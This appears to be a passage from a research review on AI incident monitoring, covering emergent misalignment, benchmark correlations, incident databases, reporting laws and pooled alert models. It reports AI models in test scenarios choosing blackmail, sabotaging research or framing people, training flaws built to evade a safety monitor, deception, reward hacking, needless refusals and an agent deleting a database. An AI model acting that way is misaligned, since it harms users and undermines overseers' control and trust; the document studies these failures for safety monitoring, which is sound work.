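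*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments, covering 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception and sycophancy. Ten of the datasets each contained 1,000 answers with one type of flaw in one subject area, and the flaws were subtle enough to evade a safety monitor. Six contained harmless questions and answers. The other 16 came from two real training collections, either left clean or mixed with flawed examples that made up 10%, 25% or 50% of the data.

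The team measured each failure mode with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option, and sampled 20 answers per question. They said a failure had emerged only if its increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training caused in the same model.

Training on narrow, flawed data made a wide range of failures more common. The choice of dataset explained more of the variation than the choice of model or failure mode. Chen and colleagues had an AI system read each dataset and score how coherently it pushed a model towards each failure. Each dataset's highest score, whichever failure it was for, had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that emerged. Their forecasting model relied almost entirely on this score, and the specific failure that the data resembled mattered much less. They attribute this to the trained model adopting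 a broadly misaligned persona.

These results are strong evidence that failures can rise together, but mainly because of a change shared by all categories, as with Product A. They don't establish that deception rises more often with sycophancy than with, say, reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). Branches might still explain some of the variation, since only about 22% of the test combinations produced a failure and some failures emerged far more readily than others. Chen and colleagues have released their data, so another team could group the 16 failure modes into branches and run the test.

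*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven. A model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer to that question would be afterwards. Some of the unevenness therefore comes from the original model, so two products built on different models may have different patterns of related failures.

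Failures probably rise and fall together less in ordinary use than in the experiments, because the researchers designed most of the flawed data to cause harm. A routine product update is unlikely to contain a thousand examples with the same defect.

### Fixes that stay narrow

Improvements often spread less widely than emergent misalignment does. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. The model took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, compared several ways of training it not to do so.

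| Training data | Approximate size | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same approach with more data | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About the same as the best result above |

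Training on scenarios like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data generalised better, although that data involved no tools and put the user, not the AI, in the dilemma. Similarly, the released model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

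This is evidence against borrowing across a whole tree but compatible with borrowing within a narrow branch. The test-like training lowered the average rate across blackmail, sabotage and framing, which are closely related, but its effect did not extend to more distant misbehaviour. We can't tell from this design how closely the three failures moved together, because the training scenarios were designed to resemble the test and the reported rate is an average.

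How far a fix generalises also depends on how the developer made it. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents developed training methods for ten failures, mostly one at a time. When the agents optimised against three to five benchmarks for a failure, the leading method also improved the score on another benchmark for that failure, which they had never seen, in all ten cases. The improvement did not generalise when they optimised against a single benchmark.

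Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, says more generally in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an informed judgement about one company's models rather than a measured correlation.

The correlation between two failures therefore depends on what an update changed. A high correlation estimated from updates that altered a model's general character may not hold for an update that patched a single behaviour.

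Suppose a branch has three common failures, each with ten reports against ten expected, and a rare one with two reports against 0.5. With a prior of the same strength as in the earlier examples (*b* = 2), the estimate for the rare failure is 1.6. The developer then trains the model specifically to avoid one of the common failures, and its reports fall to zero. The branch average drops to 0.67 and the estimate for the rare failure drops to 1.33, although nothing about the rare failure has changed. A team that knows what each update targeted can leave the patched failure out of the average, but a team outside the company may not know this.

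### Failures that move in opposite directions

Some fixes for one AI failure make another worse. A developer who makes a chatbot more cautious may reduce how often it helps with harmful requests but increase how often it refuses harmless ones. Ezell and colleagues note that rewarding a model during training for refusing malicious requests can lead it to refuse too often.

The same trade-off appears across models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared 134 models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, with their scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look suspicious. The correlations were between −0.67 and −0.77.

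Needless refusals and harmful compliance both depend on the model's threshold for refusing, so a taxonomy of causes could put them in one branch. Suppose an update makes a model less cautious. Needless refusals fall to ten reports against 20 expected, and harmful compliance, which is rare, has two reports against 0.5 expected. Borrowing from needless refusals, whose ratio is 0.5, gives harmful compliance an estimate of (2 + 1)/(0.5 + 2), or 1.2. An analyst who knew that the two failures moved in opposite directions could use the inverse of that ratio, which is 2, and the estimate would be 2.4. The drop in needless refusals is useful evidence about harmful compliance, but an ordinary tree can't record that the relationship is inverse. MedDRA has the same limitation, as the blood counts in the tadalafil trials showed.

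### What benchmark scores have in common

The closest thing to a direct test of branches is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of 16 models. The prompts covered 18 categories of harm, such as theft, weapons and hate speech. They collected ten answers to each prompt in each language from each configuration, about 1.9 million in all, and had a language model judge whether the answers were safe.

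A model that refused one type of harmful request generally refused the others too. The leading factor in the results was 7.4 times as strong as the next, and Zhang's team required a ratio of at least 3 before treating safety as a single trait. On a second set of prompts, the ratio was only 3.3, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere.

The team then adjusted for each model's overall safety and each prompt's difficulty, and checked whether the remaining errors were related. In effect, this removes the overall part and looks for a branch part, with prompts as leaves and harm categories as branches. The average correlation between two prompts' remaining errors was 0.027 within a category and 0.004 between categories.

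The difference is statistically clear but tiny. If every pair of prompts in a category of 18 had a correlation of 0.027, the average of 17 prompts would explain less than 1% of the remaining variation in the 18th. Categories still matter a little, because weak correlations between single prompts can add up over a whole category, and the models agreed only moderately on which categories were hardest. But a team estimating how often a model complies with one type of harmful request would learn far more from the model's overall compliance rate than from prompts about the same harm. The 61 configurations also provide less evidence than 61 separate models would, since many are the same model at a different setting.

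Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviour and found more than one factor. They analysed eight benchmarks with a method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. The benchmarks fell into three groups, which differ from those their stated purposes would suggest.

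| Group | Benchmark | Intended to test | How it scores answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | Adversarial Humanities Benchmark | Refusing harmful requests | Language model |
| | OR-Bench-Hard (reversed) | Answering harmless requests | Language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Text-comparison model |
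| | Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases |
| | Health-ORSC | Judging harm in context | Matching set phrases |

Five of the benchmarks test refusal of harmful requests, but they are spread across all three groups, whereas a tree based on stated purpose would have put them together. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are closely correlated (0.89), but refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01).

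The groups also correspond to scoring methods. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as judge, and both in the contextual group search for set phrases. With only eight benchmarks, this could be a coincidence, but the results within each group may also be related partly because the benchmarks share a scoring method. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) makes that explanation more plausible. It tested 13 open models on every combination of five benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods, and changing the scoring method altered the results more than changing the prompts did. Incident data could have the same problem if different people or programs label different branches, because each labeler's habits would make the failures within a branch look related.

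In the crossed study, the benchmarks agreed on which models were safer for concrete misuse such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Results for privacy also differ widely between other studies. In Zhang and colleagues' data, models handled requests for personal information better than any other category, with 97.8% of answers safe. In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025), the six best models each gave safe answers to fewer than half of the prompts on privacy and impersonation, although each averaged above 83% across ten domains. The models and prompts differ, but it would be unwise to let a category measured this inconsistently influence its sibling categories.

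Borrowing between categories depends on whether their departures from the usual level are related, so a low score in one domain does not itself count against it. If every model does badly on privacy, the expected number of privacy failures should already be high, and the ratio of observed to expected failures can still rise and fall with the ratios in other categories.

All these benchmark studies compare different models, whereas a monitoring team mostly follows changes in one product. Failure rates may correlate across models because some developers are more careful than others about every type of failure, even if individual updates change each rate separately. The fine-tuning experiments are closer to what a monitoring team needs because they measure the same model before and after a change. None of the studies groups its failures by a published incident taxonomy, such as CSET's or MIT's,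 so whether failures in the same branch rise and fall together remains untested for the taxonomies a team would use.

### Grouping by cause or by harm

The evidence favours grouping failures by cause when borrowing information between categories. Zhang and colleagues sorted prompts by harm, and those categories explained almost nothing once they had accounted for a model's general willingness to comply. A harm tree would separate help with theft from help with hate speech, but a cause tree could group both under compliance with harmful requests, where their failure rates do move together. Emergent misalignment fits this interpretation, because the flaw in the training data predicted the number of failures that followed better than the subject of the data did.

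By contrast, a stricter refusal policy might reduce financial losses from chatbots that help fraudsters, but not those from agents that buy the wrong item.

The evidence for grouping failures by cause is still indirect. A direct test would sort the same failures into both trees, then check which tree has the larger gap between within-branch and between-branch correlations. It would also need to account for coding errors, which are more likely in the cause tree and could cancel its advantage.

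The two schemes can also be combined, with causes as branches and harms as leaves. A branch for compliance with harmful requests could contain theft, weapons and hate speech, each with its own estimate. Needless refusals would need a separate branch or a reversed sign. This keeps the detail a team needs to judge severity, while estimates borrow from failures that share a mechanism. The causes need to be narrow, however. Hoffmann's category of AI failure, for example, could include both an agent that deletes a database and a chatbot that refuses a harmless question, and there is no evidence that these rise together.

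### From test scores to reported incidents

Correlations between test scores may not carry over to incident reports. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that a shorter test which reproduces a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Two kinds of test can also give different results for the same change. When Chen and colleagues removed suspect examples from a real training dataset, the resulting models usually did better on multiple-choice questions but showed little advantage in an automated audit that held conversations with them.

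Reports also depend on what people do with a product. A model update might raise the tendency to give bad medical advice and the tendency to delete files by the same proportion, but a coding tool would receive few reports of the first and a health chatbot few of the second. The two failures would look unrelated in either product's reports even though they are related in the model. Unrelated failures can also look related when a product gains users. If its user base doubles and the expected counts stay the same, the ratios for all categories double, and the team would see a correlation that the model's behavior did not cause.

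## What can be counted in AI incident data, and against what baseline?

The observed-to-expected ratio compares reports with other reports, which works well when there are millions of them. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System*, counted 32,815,201 drug safety reports on 11 March 2026, the day the FDA moved them to that system. About 2.1 million of them had arrived in 2025, an average of about 5,700 a day. The AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports that month, collected over more than five years, which is fewer than the FDA received on an average day in 2025.

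Drug reports also follow a fairly uniform format. Many fields are blank (38.5% of reports omit the patient's age), and the FDA warns of duplicates and unverified claims. But a usable report names a product and a reaction, which is all the two-by-two table needs. AI incidents usually reach a database as news stories, which often leave out the model behind the product. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of attacks that involved AI, names a model for only 119 of the 289 cyberattacks it lists.

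The AI database's reports cover only 1,366 incidents. These are split very unevenly among the 24 subdomains of MIT's domain taxonomy, where an even split would give each about 57. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the vast majority of incidents in the "malicious actors" domain are frauds, scams and targeted manipulation. In the domain for system failures, most incidents fall under a lack of capability or robustness. If these two subdomains held 60% of all incidents, the other 22 would average about 25 each.

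A product with 20 incidents would then have an expected count of 20 × 25/1,366, or 0.37, in one of the smaller subdomains. Under the usual IC rule, four of its 20 incidents would have to fall in that subdomain to raise an alert.

### When the background moves

A large and varied database also keeps the expected counts stable. Suppose a small database holds 1,000 incidents, 100 of which involve self-harm. One chatbot appears in 40 incidents, eight of which involve self-harm. The expected count is 4, the ratio is 2, and the lower end of the IC interval is −0.25, so there is no alert.

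Editors then add 500 deepfake incidents to the database. Self-harm's share of all incidents falls from 10% to 6.7%, and the chatbot's expected count falls to 2.7. The ratio rises to 3 and the lower end of the interval to 0.26, which raises an alert even though none of the new incidents involve the chatbot. In the FDA's database, 500 extra reports would make no visible difference.

TechRound (2026) reports that deepfakes accounted for 179 of the 346 incidents that the AI Incident Database logged in 2025.

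### Three reasons for a count to rise

The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × chance that someone reports the harm

Suppose people hold 10 million conversations with a chatbot in one year, 20 per million cause harm, and 5% of the harms reach a database. That gives 10 reports. The next year there are 30 million conversations, only 10 per million cause harm, and 10% of the harms reach the database. The number of reports triples to 30, even though the rate of harm per conversation has halved.

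Press accounts often give only the count. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That increase could reflect more harm per use, more use, more reporting or any combination of the three.

Drug databases lack exposure data too, but the observed-to-expected ratio partly avoids the problem. If twice as many patients take a drug, reports of all its reactions double, so do the expected counts, and the ratios stay the same. A team monitoring AI could instead compare a count with last year's count, or with the number it would expect from the product's exposure and the usual rate of harm. The table shows how the choice of baseline affects the ratio for one uncommon failure of one product, assuming that the ratio starts at 1 and the product makes up a small part of the database.

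| What changes | Baseline: other reports | Baseline: last year's count | Baseline: exposure × usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the product doubles | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All the product's failures become twice as common | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The press covers the product twice as much | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| This failure alone becomes twice as common | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The press covers this failure of the product twice as much | 2 | 2 | 2 |

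Comparing reports with other reports removes the most distortions, but it misses a general increase in failures. This is a serious gap for AI because flawed training made many kinds of failure more common at once in the experiments on emergent misalignment. The exposure baseline would detect such a change if the team knew the exposure. No baseline distinguishes between the last two rows.

### A bias that a whole branch shares

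Pooling reduces random error because chance raises the counts in some categories and lowers them in others, but it can't remove an error that shifts them all the same way. Suppose a wave of stories about chatbots and mental health makes people twice as likely to report a failure in that branch, while the failures remain as common as before. If three reports were expected in each category, each receives six, so the ratio of observed to expected reports is 2 even though the true ratio is 1.

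| Categories pooled | Reports | Expected | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.7 to 4.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| 100 | 600 | 300 | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

The estimate is equally wrong in every row, but only the first interval includes the true value. With ten categories, an analyst would be confident of an increase that never happened. Partial pooling does not prevent this, because the press coverage raises all the sibling categories together, which makes them look similar, and the model pools similar categories more strongly.

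The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts them into ten themes of five to 27 incidents each. The political influence theme has 25 incidents, 14 of which concern Kosovo, judging by their titles. After noticing reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election, Atherton deliberately searched back through local coverage for cases that the international press had missed.

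Without Kosovo, the theme would have had 11 incidents. A team that expected 11 and saw 25 would calculate a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 3.4. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. The searches were a sensible way to fill a gap in the record, but they make the count depend on where an editor looked. They had begun earlier: Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April (2026) describes concentrated searches of Balkan news sources.

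Annual counts also depend on which date is used. The May to July batch includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and a faulty earthquake warning from February 2023. Counting by date of entry would put both in 2026, while counting by date of event would keep changing the totals for past years as older incidents are added.

Incidents in the database average four news reports each, but those involving self-driving cars average 7.5, so a team should count incidents rather than reports.

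### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Two 2026 papers try to go beyond raw counts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) first has the analyst state exactly what to count, using a template with four parts: the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In its main example, the subject is conversations between US users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

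The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Direct measurements come first, then combinations of partial sources, then experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains and calls the question unclassifiable. This rule prevents a common mistake, which is to treat missing data as an absence of harm. Otherwise, the two trends determine a label:

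| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

For the self-harm question, the AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The 12 included safety tests and general warnings as well as individual cases, and one drew on OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. It listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in December 2026, by the OECD's count, and had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues removed general stories and duplicates, which made up most of the monitor's extra matches, leaving one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

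OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to all US chatbot users, estimating that there were 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. From this they estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

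The paper estimates harm from OpenAI's tests of how often its models gave an undesired response: about 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Total harm rose by a factor of 1.7, but harm per conversation fell by about 44%, so the paper applies the label "mitigating". It stresses that the label does not measure scale, and that a harm can grow in total while it becomes rarer per use.

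The label depends heavily on OpenAI, whose tests of its own models account for the entire fall in harm per use. Those tests used especially challenging conversations, so the estimated level of harm is probably too high. Mengesha and colleagues correctly argue that a constant error cancels out in comparisons between years, which is the best reason to prefer trends to levels. But they also note that OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60%, so its figures represent the whole market less well in the second year than in the first.

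They allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate. This gave a 59% chance of "mitigating", a 32% chance of "unclassifiable" and a 10% chance of "escalating".

Deliberate harm is harder to classify, because attackers don't disclose how often they try, and failed attacks go unreported. Cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable. About half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database are intentional, so the framework may be unable to classify much of the record.

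### Checking press reports against compulsory ones

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows from disease surveillance, where officials often must act before they have reliable case counts. It assigns each kind of incident to one of six phases: no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, endemic and unmitigated, endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. Its statistical procedure corrects for reporting delays, exposure and press attention as far as the data allow.

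Self-driving cars are an unusual case in which the results can be checked. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, had 75 self-driving incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months.

From January 2019, the AI database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12. Allowing for late press reports raised it to 0.20 at best, which was not statistically significant. The phases that the procedure assigned from each series matched in 15% of months, when chance alone would produce 10%. (The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, although its dates span only 74, so the exact figures need checking.)

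Some of this disagreement was unavoidable, because the AI database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the state recorded collisions in every month, so those 46 months could not match. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is better but still poor. The press also tends to ignore minor collisions, so the AI database might track serious crashes more closely than collisions in general.

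Incidents per month were roughly flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that the number of incidents reflects more driving rather than greater danger. But the decline in the per-mile rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27).

They conclude that people who know the industry should decide the phase, using the statistics as one input. To show this is possible, they read the AI database's reports and picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022, and its withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. But they already knew what had happened. A better test would be to give experts the reports month by month and record their judgements before showing them the collision data.

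There are no compulsory reports of deepfake incidents to check against. Abraham and colleagues used 296 incidents and estimated exposure from the stars (a kind of public bookmark) that users had given eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for press attention with Google search data, they found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022, which they labelled endemic and unmitigated. The finding held when they changed the model's settings, but this doesn't test whether stars are a good measure of use. Any growth in use that the stars miss will look like growth in risk.

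One of the two frameworks assigns deepfake incidents to a phase, while the other leaves deepfake scams unclassified, even though three people worked on both papers. Abstaining seems safer when nobody knows how many people the scammers targeted.

Both frameworks analyze each kind of harm separately, without sharing information between related kinds. Their exposure estimates could be used in a pooled model, because the expected count in the gamma-Poisson formula is exposure multiplied by the usual rate. But an error in a product's estimated use would shift all its ratios in the same direction, and pooling wouldn't remove the error.

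### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting would help with the third factor, the willingness to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., June 2025) recommended adverse event reporting as a way to learn what harm AI does in practice. The reporting duties that legislators have written since, and those already in the EU AI Act, cover much less than the drug safety system does.

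| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 (high-risk systems) | National authorities for high-risk systems; the EU AI Office for the most powerful general models |
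| California SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |

Sidhu and colleagues point out that New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adopts California's definition. Mengesha and colleagues note that the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure. The EU's reports go to different authorities, none of which is required to combine or publish them. Outside analysts may therefore never see the reports, and even the authorities may see only part of the total.

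These thresholds suit an emergency service, which needs to hear about disasters quickly. They are much less useful for pooling, which uses common, minor failures to inform estimates of rare, serious ones. When Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database, for example, nobody died or was injured, so the event would not meet California's definition. A hundred similar deletions would not meet it either, even though they would be good evidence about what the agent might do next. Apart from California's clause on deceptive models, the laws also leave out most near misses.

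California may expand its incident reporting rules. An executive order of September 2026 asked state agencies for recommendations on doing so, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced on 18 November next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

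### A developer's own logs

AI companies see far more incidents than they have to report. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The newest entry in the AI Incident Database that autumn was number 1697.

A developer can count conversations, users and the actions its agents take, so it knows its exposure and can calculate an incident rate for each version of a model. This removes the largest uncertainty in the public data. But nobody can read millions of conversations, so the developer relies on programs called classifiers to flag suspicious ones, and these programs make mistakes.

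Suppose a developer uses a classifier to screen 10 million conversations, 1,000 of which contain a certain failure. The classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 9,999 | 10,899 | – |
| The failure becomes twice as common | 1,800 | 9,998 | 11,798 | +8% |
| An update raises the false-flag rate to 0.12% | 900 | 11,999 | 12,899 | +18% |

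A tiny change in the classifier affects the reported count more than a doubling of the real problem. OpenAI also warns about its self-harm figures, and Mengesha and colleagues repeat, that small differences in measurement can greatly change the reported number when an event is very rare. If one classifier covers several related failures, an update could shift the counts for that whole branch of the taxonomy at once. Pooling the raw flags would achieve very little, because the counts are already so large that chance hardly matters.

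The counts become small again when people check the flags. Reviewers with time to read 500 flags would find about 41 real cases, or about two for each of 20 failure types. Partial pooling was designed for data this sparse. The reviewed cases also have a known exposure, so they are better data for trying pooling than any public database.

Privacy limits how much reviewers can read. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies can remove names or combine records, but that attackers have still recovered sensitive information from data treated this way. Cloud providers or other companies that build on the model may also hold some of the evidence, so a developer's count of conversations may not cover every place where its model can fail.

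Automated monitors miss many incidents as well. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and monitors caught the rest. Even a perfect classifier would record only what the model wrote or did. A log may contain dangerous medical advice, but the developer won't learn whether the user followed it unless someone reports what happened.

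## How could a monitoring team build and test a pooled alert system?

No published study appears to have tested a pooled alert system on the cases that reviewers confirm in a developer's own logs. A team that wanted one could adapt methods from drug safety and AI evaluation, in six steps:

1. Freeze one version of the taxonomy, with the instructions for applying it.
2. Choose the parent level, which determines which failures borrow from each other.
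3. Calculate expected counts from the previous version of the model.
4. Fit the pooled model to the new version's counts.
5. Set the alert threshold on periods with no known change.
6. Review alerts within a stated number of hours, and record which were right.

### Clusters for finding failures, fixed categories for counting them

AI companies can already build categories automatically. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that does this at Anthropic. A language model summarises each conversation, and an algorithm groups summaries with similar meanings into clusters. The model then names the clusters and arranges them under a few dozen broad headings. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right broad category 94% of the time. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

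Anthropic's safety staff used Clio when they didn't know what to look for. In October 2024, for example, they ran it on conversations in which Claude used its new ability to operate a computer. They also used it to check their safety classifiers, which often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A monitoring team could look for such errors before they distort the counts in a pooled model.

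But clusters make poor leaves. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the current system, Anthropic Insights, and explains that two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation goes into only one cluster, although about 10% of them cover several topics. For research, the system also drops clusters with too few conversations or users, and merges some small ones. Those rules protect privacy, but they would remove many of the rare failures that most need pooling. (Clio's safety runs did not use the minimum sizes.)

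Cluster names can also exaggerate harm. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance may be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a language model required to find a problem in every conversation will report one even when there is none. A frozen taxonomy therefore needs a "no failure" option. Anthropic recommends fixed classifiers for measuring how common a behaviour is, and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

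Automatic hierarchies also group conversations by topic rather than by how the model fails. *Urania* (2025) presents a similar system that sorts about 4,000 summaries under about 70 headings. In one of its examples, a chemical company's profile falls under "Broad AI Applications, Ethics, and General Knowledge". Such a heading may help someone browse, but there is no reason to expect the failures under it to become more frequent together. Urania also uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the output. This could be a problem for alerts about rare failures, which may depend on one person's data.

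Grouping medical terms by similarity gives mixed results too. In *Automated Generation of Custom MedDRA Queries Using SafeTerm Medical Map*, the program's best setting found an average of 42% of the terms on the FDA's lists, and 49% of the terms it chose were correct. A looser setting found 84%, but only 11% of its choices were correct. Changing one group's name from "volume depletion" to MedDRA's preferred term, "hypovolaemia", raised the F1 score from 0.07 to 0.34. Experts could use such a list as a first draft, but they would need to edit it heavily.

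A team could use clustering to suggest new leaves and add them only in the next version of the taxonomy. It would then need to recode a sample of the old model's conversations, because a new leaf has no expected count until someone has looked for that failure in them.

### Expected counts from the previous version

Before seeing any alerts, the team should choose the parent level at which failures have risen and fallen together across past updates. So far, failures grouped by narrow cause seem more likely to do this than failures grouped by type of harm.

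To find a leaf's expected count, the team divides the number of confirmed cases under the old version by the number of conversations it searched under that version, then multiplies the result by the number it has searched under the new version. It should count only conversations in which the failure could occur, such as conversations about law when the failure is invented case law.

In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the term "operational profile" for the mix of tasks that users bring. In their tests, GPT-4o scored 91% on one set of reasoning questions and 55% on another, so its overall reliability depended heavily on which kind of question users asked. They also assume that each task starts in a fresh session. But an agent that remembers earlier mistakes can repeat them,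 so a monitoring team should count one case per session or per user, not every repetition.

The comparison is cleaner if the old and new data come from about the same time. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, aggregated results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The sampling window included a model release so that METR could compare use before and after it. A developer that releases a model gradually could compare both versions in the same week, preferably with users assigned at random.

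The team must also keep its counting method the same. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recalibrating alert thresholds after a model update or a change to safety filters, and logging each decision. If the team has to replace a classifier, it can run the old and new ones on the same stored conversations to measure how their results differ.

Language models often assign the labels, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) warns against running statistics directly on their raw scores. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a framework for assessing a model's reliability as a grader while answering the main research question. For incident alerts, people would need to check a random sample from every branch, including conversations the classifier did not flag.

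### Pooled models in AI evaluation

The gamma-Poisson update is enough for a first version. A robust prior can reduce borrowing when a leaf's own data conflict with its siblings'. A fuller model would estimate every level together, as AI evaluators already do with test results.

*HiBayES*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is the best-known example of this kind of pooling. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) treat test questions as nested within subdomains and domains, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also affects the estimate for another. They recommend the method particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, which are common because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. They also run three checks that would suit a monitoring team: that the prior implies plausible results, that separate runs of the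 computation agree, and that the chosen model predicts new data better than the alternatives.

The HiBayES examples don't show whether pooling improves accuracy, because no one knows the model's true success rates. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47% and 84%. With so many answers, each rate could be estimated well with little information from the other. Another example, with ten attempts per agent task, is closer to sparse incident data.

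Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compared HiBayES, which pools results, with a model that does not, using artificial data with a true overall reliability of 58.6%. Each of the four subdomains had between 100 and 1,000 results. With the correct mix of tasks, HiBayES missed the true figure by 1.1 percentage points and the model without pooling missed it by 0.8. This is weak evidence against pooling because the difference is small compared with HiBayES's 90% interval, which was 5.5 points wide, and the test scored only the overall figure, not the individual categories.

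These methods estimate performance on planned tests, so the number of attempts is known and the failures do not depend on who reports them. They provide no rule for when a rate has risen enough to justify an alert. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES*, a summary for general readers, mentions estimating correlations across related tasks and domains as a possible extension. A monitoring team would need such correlations before relying on its tree.

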